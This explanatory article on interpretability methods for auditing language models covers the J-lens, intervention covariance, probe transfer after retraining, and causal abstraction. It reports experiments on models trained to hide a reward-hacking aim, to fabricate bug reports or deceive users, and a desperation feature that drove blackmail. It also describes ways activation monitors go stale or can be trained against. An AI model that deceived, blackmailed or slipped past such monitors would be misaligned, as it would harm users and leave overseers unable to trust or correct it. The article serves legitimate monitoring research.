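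In another case, researchers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used in training and to hide this aim. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. This is promising for audits, but the researchers knew what they had planted, and such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces.

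The researchers also tried to change internal states through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for the model. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, they gave the model 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and asked it for a progress report. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 ethics-related word directions raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

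On a second test, which used hidden instructions to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such directions raised it to 0.23. The removal also made the untrained model worse, so some of the effect is unrelated to the training. Still, the experiments suggest that developers can train on text and then check what changed using a fixed internal readout that isn't part of the training objective.

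### Criticism of the J-lens

Much of the public argument has been about consciousness, because Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, a hypothesised system in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective), Erik Hoel calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also objects that the study drops most requirements for a workspace except those that come with being able to report something.

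Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and acknowledge that it lacks the brain's recurrent loops. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see close parallels with the human workspace but also discuss limits and propose further tests. According to *J-Space* (2026), they consider the evidence that the information is widely available strong and the signs of self-monitoring preliminary. An auditor can use the word scores without resolving these questions.

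Hoel's objection that the Jacobian adds little matters more for auditing. An older method, the logit lens, applies the final readout to earlier layers, which is equivalent to setting J to the identity. Gurnee and colleagues agree that it captures much of the same structure. But they found that on multi-step questions, removing J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens directions, and that the logit lens showed neither "reward" nor "bias" in the model with the hidden aim. The J-lens also works outside Anthropic's models. *J-Space* reproduced the spider readout in the open model Gemma 3 4B.

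The lens can also miss things that affect the model. In a forum comment, Viswanath reports splitting concept vectors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and finding that the part outside the J-space affected the model even when it answered that it noticed nothing. Averaging may also hide some effects, because a direction that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds that the lens favours "coherent" features, whose effects grow consistently through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues themselves warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, so an absence of worrying words isn't evidence of safety.

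### Making the same intervention in two copies

An intervention's effect on the output stays fixed only if both copies of a model undergo the same intervention. In the toy network from the beginning, the activation was (2, 1) and the readout was (1, −1). After the 90-degree rotation, they were (−1, 2) and (1, 1). Setting coordinate 1 to zero gives an output of −1 in the original and 2 in the rotated copy, because zeroing that coordinate is a different intervention in each copy.

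Mean ablation avoids this by replacing an activation with its average over some set of texts. If the average is (1, 0) in the original, it is (0, 1) in the rotated copy, and the output after the replacement is 1 in both. The average rotates with the activations, so the intervention is covariant.

Rotation also doesn't change the effect of zeroing a head's whole output, since a rotated zero vector is still zero. But in models with biases, other changes that leave the model's behavior intact can alter this effect. Suppose we add a constant vector c to every value in a head and subtract cW_O from the layer's output bias. Attention weights add up to 1, so the two changes cancel. Zeroing the head then removes the added constant but not the bias correction, so the modified model behaves differently from the original with the same head zeroed. Mean ablation gives the same result in both models because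 the head's average output includes the constant.

The Right way to remove a direction also depends on the symmetries of the space. Projecting out a steering vector v is covariant in the residual stream because the symmetries there preserve angles. The symmetries of attention values include stretches, so removing v there also requires a probe w to measure how much of v is present. Replacing h with h − ((h·w)/(v·w))v works in any coordinates because it uses only the pairings of w with h and v. Adding a J-lens vector to the residual stream is consistent under rotations, but its strength must be set relative to a reference length. Murphy and Brostow use the typical length of the stream.

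### Activations the model would never produce

A covariant intervention can still be misleading, because the altered activation may be unlike anything that occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* for interventions that copy individual coordinates from one activation to another. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. They show that copying coordinates eventually leaves the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes, which depends on the coordinates used.

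In tests of three common methods, the altered activations all differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. The methods were shifting activations along the difference between two average activations, replacing them with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and exchanging subspaces selected by training.

This is harmless if the difference has no effect on later layers, or if the activation stays within the region where the model behaves as intended. But it may also activate a pathway that is normally inactive. In the disc example, a neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5) never activates on natural activations, because h₁ + h₂ is at most about 1.41, but it outputs 0.5 on the combined activation (1, 1). If this neuron pushes the model's output in the expected direction, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the model never uses.

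Mean ablation has the same weakness. If activations lie around a circle, their mean is at the centre, where there are no natural activations. The blackmail experiment could have this problem too, since removing 28 word directions at every position may produce states that ordinary prompts never do.

Grant and colleagues suggest training the procedure that selects subspaces with a penalty for altered activations that diverge from natural ones. In a language model, this reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy, and a variant improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They present the penalty as a first step. It doesn't help with interventions that involve no training, such as zeroing a head.

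### Cost, coverage and choice of inputs

| | Weight products | J-lens scores | Effects of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Matrix arithmetic on each head, without running the model | Backward passes over 10 to 1,000 short texts, once per model, then one matrix multiplication per layer | At least one extra run for each component and prompt |
| Concepts with no single word | Don't name concepts | Appear as fragments or not at all | Testable, if someone has a direction or suitable contrasting prompts |
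| Dependence on chosen inputs | None, but they show only what a head can do | Some, through the texts averaged over; the scores also describe one prompt at a time | Strong |

The J-lens outperformed the older lenses with as few as 10 texts, and changing the kind of text didn't meaningfully improve it. Its main limitation is that it can only show single tokens, so for "blackmail", which spans several, it showed only "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for about 12,700 words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. It works about as well for four-token words as for single tokens, but it needs a few hundred runs per word and sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step. A phrase such as "intends to mislead the user" would still need a separate method.

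Researchers can intervene on a feature without having a word for it, but they need a good candidate to test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both responded to the word "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect, apparently because that feature concerned numerical colour codes. Of several features related to desperation in Haiku 4.5, only one led the model to blackmail when strengthened.

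The researchers then asked another model to predict which of three to five similar features would have an effect. Given example texts and the output words each feature promotes, it scored 0.446 on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one connects to. Each connection is the product of the direction one feature writes and the direction another reads, so the pairing is fixed, although the researchers also weighted it by how often the features were active together.

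The effect of an intervention can be the same in every copy of a model and still vary with the prompt. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) scores heads by what they add to the residual stream when a model gives unfair answers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, scores from direct answers correlated at only 0.29 to 0.49 with scores from answers that followed written reasoning, even after a correction for noise. Only nine unfair answers with written reasoning were usable, so these correlations are rough estimates.

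The attention heads that represent a concept most consistently are not necessarily the ones that affect behaviour most. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by their causal effect on answers, and separately by how well their activity represented the same concept across formats such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The top 20 heads in each ranking had almost no heads in common.

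## Does an internal property survive further training or retraining?

No exact rule converts a probe or steering vector from the old model to the new one after further training, so developers have to measure whether it still works. Models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly keep its activation coordinates, so a probe or vector is more likely to transfer between them than between separately pretrained models, which share almost none.

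### Coordinates within one family

Sweeney also paired the residual-stream coordinates of different public models by correlation, ignoring sign. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version with further training on mathematics, 96.2% of coordinates paired with the same-numbered coordinate. Between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all coordinates did. The pairing can identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in every coordinate. It matched a sibling of that parent in 91.5% of coordinates, and the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B in 0.2%.

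A tool can still fail when the coordinates stay in place. Sweeney applied a sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B to the mathematics version of that model and got a normalized error of 0.67, where a perfect reconstruction would score 0. Relabelling the coordinates first made the error larger, so displaced coordinates weren't the cause.

Sweeney compared separately pretrained models and kept only the coordinates that matched the same partner with the same sign on several kinds of text. This left 28 of 896 coordinates (3.1%) for the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and 10 of 2,048 (0.5%) for two TinyLlama models. Even these pairs were only loosely alike. When Sweeney shifted both coordinates in a Qwen pair by eight standard deviations, the changes in the two models' logits had an average correlation of about 0.18.

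Saved checkpoints can help to recover a lost correspondence between models' coordinates. Sweeney fine-tuned one base model in separate runs, each with a different random relabelling of the coordinates, saved a checkpoint every two steps, and tried to match the coordinates of the final models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B after 1,500 steps, chaining the matches between neighbouring checkpoints recovered 91.1% of coordinates on average, compared with 60.3% for matching the final models directly. For Llama-3.2-1B, chaining did slightly worse than direct matching (66.9% versus 70.3%), because one bad link between checkpoints corrupts the rest of the chain. In the worst run, two bad links out of 750 left only 0.3% of coordinates correctly matched.

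But keeping a record of the initial relabelling gave 100% in every case, since training never moved a coordinate. Some record of the weights or activations is also necessary in principle. Suppose a procedure matched coordinates using only the functions that two models compute. Relabelling the second model would change the correct answer but not the model's function, so the procedure would give the same answer before and after, and be wrong at least once.

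### Do old probes still work?

In the largest test so far, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Compression hardly affected them. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of the 840 tests. After fine-tuning with adapters it fell that much in 43% of tests, or 54% when the adapter was trained on a compressed model, and about one probe in seven ended below 0.70. The properties differed widely:

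| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before the update | Tests in which it fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.85 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations (synthetic prompts) | 0.98 | 21% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording | 0.99 | 8% |

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) reports the much more reassuring result that probes for unsafe requests worked about as well after further training. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each one unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on another model's reasoning. The direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe activation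 rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between base and successor, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts.

A turn of 30 degrees sounds large, but it needn't do much damage. Suppose a probe's scores for the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are s spreads apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. If the classes form round clouds, turning the direction by an angle θ multiplies s by cos θ. At 30 degrees the probe keeps 87% of the separation, which lowers an AUROC of 0.92 only to 0.89. The probes on the reasoning models kept even more than the angles predict (88% to 98%), perhaps because activations also moved in directions that the probe ignores.

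The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, and Duan used the same set for the most stable probe in the table. The formula also explains part of Duan's ranking. Losing a fifth of the separation would lower an AUROC of 0.993 only to 0.975, but would lower one of 0.848 to 0.794, which counts as a large drop. However, the probes for personal information also seem to have lost a larger share of their separation. Duan also tested early layers, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training data.

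A probe's AUROC can stay stable while its classifications change, because AUROC measures only how the probe ranks examples. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests on the base models. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models at the same threshold. Auditors would detect this change if they fixed the threshold in advance, but not if they reported only AUROC.

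### Has the probe gone stale, or has the model changed?

When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there even though the old probes no longer detected it well. Duan also repaired the old probes without labelled examples by running the old and new models on the same prompts, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained only half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. Probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original AUROC.

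A probe's score can also fall because the model has changed, even if the probe still reads the model accurately. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, fitted probes for whether a statement is true, then fine-tuned the chat models on synthetic documents about invented companies and people. In Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUROC for separating real from fictional entities fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the model had also become worse at recognizing fiction. It now gave a 53% chance that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real, up from 3%. At least some of the fall in AUROC may therefore have occurred because the probes accurately tracked this change.

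Llama-3.3-70B gave real and fictional entities different probabilities of being real, and the same training narrowed the gap between the two averages from 87 to 50 percentage points. The AUROC of the old probes fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. So a probe's AUROC can stay almost the same while the behaviour it is supposed to track changes a great deal. To interpret either result, a developer needs a second measurement of the property that doesn't use the probe.

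The problem is harder when developers train against the probe itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, and tests updating the probe after every change to the model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that new probes regained high accuracy after such training, so toxicity was still linearly readable. Developers can easily label examples for a new toxicity probe because toxic text is easy to recognise. Labelling deception by a new model is much harder, since they would first have to know when the model was deceiving someone.

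### Old steering vectors

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed difference-of-averages steering vectors for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, through the training of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining already worked, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model.

These early vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. That is far above the roughly 0.02 expected for random directions, but it still means that the early and final vectors point in mostly different directions. An early vector can still influence a trait in the finished model, but this doesn't show that the trait kept one direction throughout, because earlier work on refusal found that quite different directions can have the same effect.

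Steering vectors also carry over between related models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning in one Qwen or Llama model usually improved it somewhat in that model's base, chat or mathematics variants.

### When do two trained models have to agree?

Separately trained models have no common starting point, but they learn to predict similar text, and in some circumstances this alone determines how their final activations are related. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., NeurIPS 2025) restates this known result and examines whether it holds approximately.

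Let f(x) be the final activation for a text x, just before the model scores the tokens, and let g(y) be the readout direction of token y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). For any reference token y₀,

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If the activations have d coordinates, choose d other tokens and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix G. Now suppose a second model, with activations f′ and matrix G′, gives the same probabilities for every text. Then f(x)G = f′(x)G′, and if G is invertible,

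f(x) = f′(x)G′G⁻¹.

The two models' final activations therefore differ only by a linear map. This result requires that the differences between readout directions and the differences between final activations each span all d dimensions. The first requirement is easy to meet because a language model has many more tokens than dimensions.

This is a strong conclusion, but it covers only the final activations, and most probes use earlier layers. It also holds only if the models produce exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models never do.

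Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can assign nearly equal probabilities even though their activations are far from linearly related. Suppose two models both give "Paris" a probability of 0.9999 as the next word. The first gives "Lyon" 0.00009 and "banana" 0.00001, and the second gives them the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is only about 0.0002. But the first model rates "Lyon" nine times as likely as "banana" and the second rates it one-ninth as likely, so their activations must encode different relations between the words. The proof similarly permutes the lower-ranked labels, then raises the probability of the top label toward 1 in both models, so that the KL divergence goes to zero while the activations stay just as far from linearly related.

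In practice, Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers that performed about equally well but had very different representations, apparently for this reason. They define a stricter distance between models, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, including unlikely labels, and prove that models close by this distance have similar representations. In synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. Language models may be better constrained than image classifiers, because the next word is often uncertain and training then rewards getting several probabilities right.

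### Does one rotation connect separately trained models?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that a rotation accounts for most of the difference between models of the same architecture. McCann studied nine public Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds. From the third layer onwards, an SAE trained on one model reconstructed the others' activations worse than predicting their average would.

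McCann then ran each pair of models on the same text and computed the Procrustes rotation, the orthogonal matrix R that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. R minimises ‖AR − B‖, where the rows of A and B are the two models' activations, and it may include a reflection. After this one rotation, the original SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other models' activations.

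Explained variance is weak evidence that the models share features. In a much smaller transformer trained on sequences of brackets, McCann's SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The recovery may therefore mostly show that the rotation lined up the directions along which activations vary most. Correlating each feature's strength in two models on the same text is a better test. In the Pythia models, the rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, but most features still behave quite differently in the two models.

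McCann's claim that R is a uniformly random rotation also conflicts with another reported result. McCann trained a separate SAE on each model, and the best-matching feature directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 *before* any rotation. If a random rotation separated the models, it would separate their feature directions too. The cosine of two random directions in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044, and the largest of 4,096 such cosines is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above zero, so the best match should have a cosine of about 0.16.

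McCann suggests that the SAEs' decoders agree while their encoders differ. This can't resolve the conflict, because a decoder has to produce its reconstruction in the model's own coordinates. A simpler explanation would be that the SAEs all started from the same random weights and their feature directions never moved far. Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can score well on standard tests even when its directions stay close to their random starting values. If so, we can't infer anything about the Pythia models from the high cosines.

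The apparent randomness of R is also less informative than it looks. One of McCann's tests is that ‖R − I‖ has the value expected of a random rotation, √(2d) = 32. But for any rotation,

‖R − I‖² = 2d(1 − c),

where c is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy. A value of 32 means only that c is zero. McCann's other test, which compares the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, is more demanding, but we should expect R to pass it anyway. Developers usually draw a network's initial weights from a distribution that favours no direction, so every rotated version of the starting network is equally likely. Gradient descent preserves this symmetry, so the finished models sit in random orientations relative to each other, whether or not they have learned the same things. Adam breaks the symmetry slightly, but most of the randomness would remain.

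Coordinates move less within a single training run than between separate models. McCann compared one Pythia model at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found ‖R − I‖ = 16.8 for the rotation R between them. McCann describes this as about half the difference between separate models, but by the formula it means that the average cosine between a direction and its original was 0.72. An SAE from one checkpoint still needed the rotation to work on the other.

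A rotation may not be enough to map activations between larger models that were pretrained separately. Sweeney tried to predict the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B from those of the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B, on text not used for fitting. The best rotation explained 15% of the variance, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47%.

Li and Shen looked for agreement between the weights themselves. They used the exact symmetries to rewrite pairs of separately trained models, choosing rewritings that let models averaged from the two sets of weights predict text well. At 160 million parameters, the averaged models were almost as good as the originals, and at billions of parameters the drop in performance was small. This is surprising evidence of shared structure, because averaging unaligned weights normally ruins a model. But Li and Shen chose the rewritings to preserve prediction on ordinary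 text, so their result gives little reason to expect agreement on properties that rarely affect such text.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Murphy and Brostow tested a version of it with J-lens vectors, which describe how a model's activations promote words in its output.

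Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families. For each model, they computed the cosine between the J-lens vectors of every pair of words in a set of 1,456, then used CKA to measure how well two models' tables of cosines agreed. In late layers, the average agreement between models from different families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. The final readout vectors alone, which don't depend on the input text, gave 0.64. When they replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept only the trained readout, agreement was still 0.57. So the layers add to the agreement, but much of it comes from the models' vocabularies.

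Next, they fitted a rotation between two models' J-lens vectors on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the vectors of 300 other words. Steering toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and "carburetor" less so. They therefore steered the receiving model with each carried-over vector, measured how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and correlated these changes with those from the model's own vector for the same word. In late layers, the correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map. In middle layers, it was 0.78 and 0.85. In both cases, the rotation's correlation was about 92% of the best linear map's. A linear map fitted only to the final readout vectors reached 0.68.

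The models also differ in how they respond to their own vectors. When Murphy and Brostow steered two models toward the same word, each with its own J-lens vector, the side effects on other words correlated at only about 0.45. So even a perfect map from one model's "dog" vector to another's would leave substantial differences in what the vectors do.

Some of the agreement extends to images. When a vector from a language model trained only on text was rotated into a model that answers questions about pictures, it could make that model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. Rotated vectors also affected image classifiers that had never been trained on text, though the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifiers' own vectors. Image models with no built-in output for words or classes showed no such agreement, even though their activations resembled those of language models.

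Murphy and Brostow offer a conjecture for why a rotation does nearly as well as any linear map. Normalization fixes the angles within each model, which makes it meaningful to compare angles between models. The angles agree only if the models have also learned similar relations between words, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. Replacing the normalization step in an image model didn't reduce how well the rotation did relative to the best linear map, so normalization can't be the whole explanation.

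### From ordinary words to deception

The evidence so far doesn't show that auditors could transfer a deception probe from a well-studied model to a new one by fitting a rotation on ordinary words.

The words used to fit a map between two models barely constrain it in directions where those words hardly vary. Suppose the vectors of all the fitted words lie in the first two of three dimensions, and both models give each word the same vector. A map that leaves the third coordinate alone and a map that flips its sign fit equally well. If deception has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) in the first model, the two maps send it to (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which have a cosine of −0.28. With thousands of words, few dimensions are completely empty, but noise can still determine the map wherever the words vary little. The average error on held-out words wouldn't reveal this, because they vary in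 the same directions as the fitted ones.

The words tested may also be poor examples of the properties alignment would target. Murphy and Brostow's main tests use single-token words and base models. The vector for "lie" promotes the word "lie", which a model may often need when helping a novelist but has little reason to write when it is lying. Refusal and other safety-relevant behaviours also depend on post-training, which base models haven't had and which differs between developers.

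Nielsen and colleagues' result also suggests that if honest answers are overwhelmingly likely on the text used to compare two models, the models can match closely on that text and still differ in how they represent unlikely answers, including deceptive ones.

Successful transfer in one direction doesn't establish that a property survived retraining. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) discusses model stitching, which maps one model's activations into another and has the second model finish the computation. Stitching can succeed even between networks trained on notably different tasks. The map only has to produce an activation that leads the second model to the right output, and it may do so using directions that had no effect in the first model.

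Grant proposes a stricter test. It rotates each model's activations so that a few dimensions hold the property of interest, then copies those dimensions between the models in both directions and within each model. The outputs should change as they would if the property had changed. In small networks trained to count, copying the dimensions for the number 5 into a network that is processing 3 objects should make it respond as if there were 5. Using this test, Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task they learned. To test for deception this way, researchers would need cases in both models where they know how the output should change when intent changes from honest to deceptive. They could use the same cases to fit a new probe directly.

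## Can a property be too invariant to say anything?

Separately trained models look more alike when we allow more flexible maps between them, as when Sweeney replaced a rotation with an unrestricted linear map. Even more flexible maps would improve the match further, until every model matched every other and a match carried no information. The same problem arises for claims about a single model. When we enlarge the group of changes that count as merely rewriting the model, our claims depend less on arbitrary coordinates, but we can also make fewer distinctions with them.

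### Three inputs in three dimensions

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes how invariance can prevent a similarity measure from distinguishing representations. Some measures that compare two representations, such as CCA, keep their value under any invertible linear map. If a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are test inputs, such a measure gives the same score to every representation in which the inputs' activations are linearly independent.

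Suppose we test two networks on three inputs, and each network has a layer with three neurons.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0.1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Network A's activations for the three inputs are equally far apart, while network B's activations for inputs 1 and 2 are nearly the same. But if we write each network's activations as a matrix with one row per input, A's matrix is the identity, so multiplying it by B's matrix gives B's activations. B's matrix is invertible, so this multiplication is one of the allowed changes, and the measure has to treat the two networks as the same. This works for any two invertible activation matrices X and Z, because X(X⁻¹Z) = Z.

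A fourth input can distinguish the two networks. The first three inputs fix the linear map, which sends an activation of (1, 1, 0) in A to (2, 0.1, 0) in B. If the fourth input produces (1, 1, 0) in A but anything other than (2, 0.1, 0) in B, no linear map relates the two networks.

Probes have the same limit. If the rows of an invertible matrix X are the activations and y is any list of labels, the probe w = X⁻¹y reproduces the labels exactly. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a probe can generally fit 1,000 statements perfectly even if their labels are random. That perfect training accuracy is the same in every equivalent copy of the model, but unlike accuracy on new statements, it carries no information about what the model represents.

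Kornblith and colleagues raise another objection, which adding inputs doesn't remove. A measure that ignores all stretching gives the same score whether two networks agree only in the directions where activations vary most or only in the directions where they barely vary.

Yao and colleagues apply this to the Platonic representation hypothesis. If any invertible linear map counts as rewriting, convergence between models is nearly trivial on a small sample. If only rotations and reflections count, models have to agree on absolute distances, which models of different widths generally can't do. So the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies the group of allowed transformations.

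### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out the steps of a particular algorithm. Suppose the task is to say whether two pairs of symbols are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for "AA BB" and no for "AA BC". One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

To test for this algorithm, researchers run the network on "AA BB" and again on "DE FG". They take the part of the activation that supposedly holds the result for the second pair, and copy it from the second run into the first. If the network uses the algorithm, the answer should change from yes to no. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

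Researchers usually search for an *alignment map*, a reversible recoding of the activations, so the part they copy doesn't have to be a set of neurons. They recode both activations, swap a few of the new coordinates and undo the recoding. In most studies, the map is a rotation.

The set of allowed maps plays the same role here as the group in Yao and colleagues' test. If some rotation gives perfect swap accuracy, some rotation will still do so after the network is rotated, because two rotations combine into one. Allowing more maps therefore makes the claim "some map works" more invariant.

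Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, though it may be infinite, as with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
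- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These are fairly mild. For example, they show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, ignoring rounding.

To see why the result holds, suppose the map recodes each activation as (v, r), where v is the value of some step in the algorithm and r identifies the input. Such a map exists because each activation belongs to only one input, so the map can compute v from the activation. Swapping in a different value v′ gives (v′, r), a combination that no input produces. The map can therefore decode it as any unused activation, including one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

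### What happens in practice?

Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on the task with two pairs. When they used rotations, swap accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. Swap accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer when they used flexible nonlinear maps, and these maps gave above 80% even on a network with random weights.

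They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the model should continue with "Juana". Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But when the weights were random, a nonlinear map gave perfect swap accuracy for models of every size. The problem therefore extends beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover these random models because they can't do the task.

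However, the maps' swap accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. On the task with two pairs, no map did much better than 50% for the algorithm that starts by copying the first symbol. A suitable map may exist even if no one can find it.

Rotations were more informative. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. Swap accuracy with rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify taking this as support for linear representations, though they are tempted to. Swap accuracy with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's task accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task itself.

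Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to older philosophical arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that nearly any physical object implements nearly any computation if we define "implementing a computation" loosely enough. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion for a minimal sense of "implement", because researchers can use even a contrived map to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also let researchers predict what the network will do on new inputs and after further training. A contrived map is unlikely to allow this, and the failure on new names supports their argument.

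They don't insist on linear maps, since some networks seem to represent things along curves. But they cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task. This seems a better reason to prefer linear maps than convenience, though it may not hold for every property.

### Linear maps can mislead too

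Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so adding it doesn't change the model's output on any input. But a swap can make the subject's gender seem to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

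Suppose the first coordinate is the new neuron, which is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The second is a direction the model uses to choose the verb, positive for "are" and negative for "is". The subjects are all singular, so "the man" might give (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5). Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "the woman" adds (1, 1) to the activation, giving (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The swap uses the gender difference to move the activation along the verb direction, although the model never connects gender to verb choice.

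They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they find a map that links gender to verb number in this way without adding any neurons.

They also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where a benchmark's hypothesis was that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers couldn't find such a variable with rotations alone, but they found one with high swap accuracy when they followed a rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates. Yet removing the whole plane this method used only lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. Later layers might have compensated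 for the loss, but the model seems to rely little on this "carry" when it adds.

The natural activations also revealed the parasite. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction in the plane, but the answer changed along the perpendicular direction. When the team instead studied subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

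### Counting every explanation

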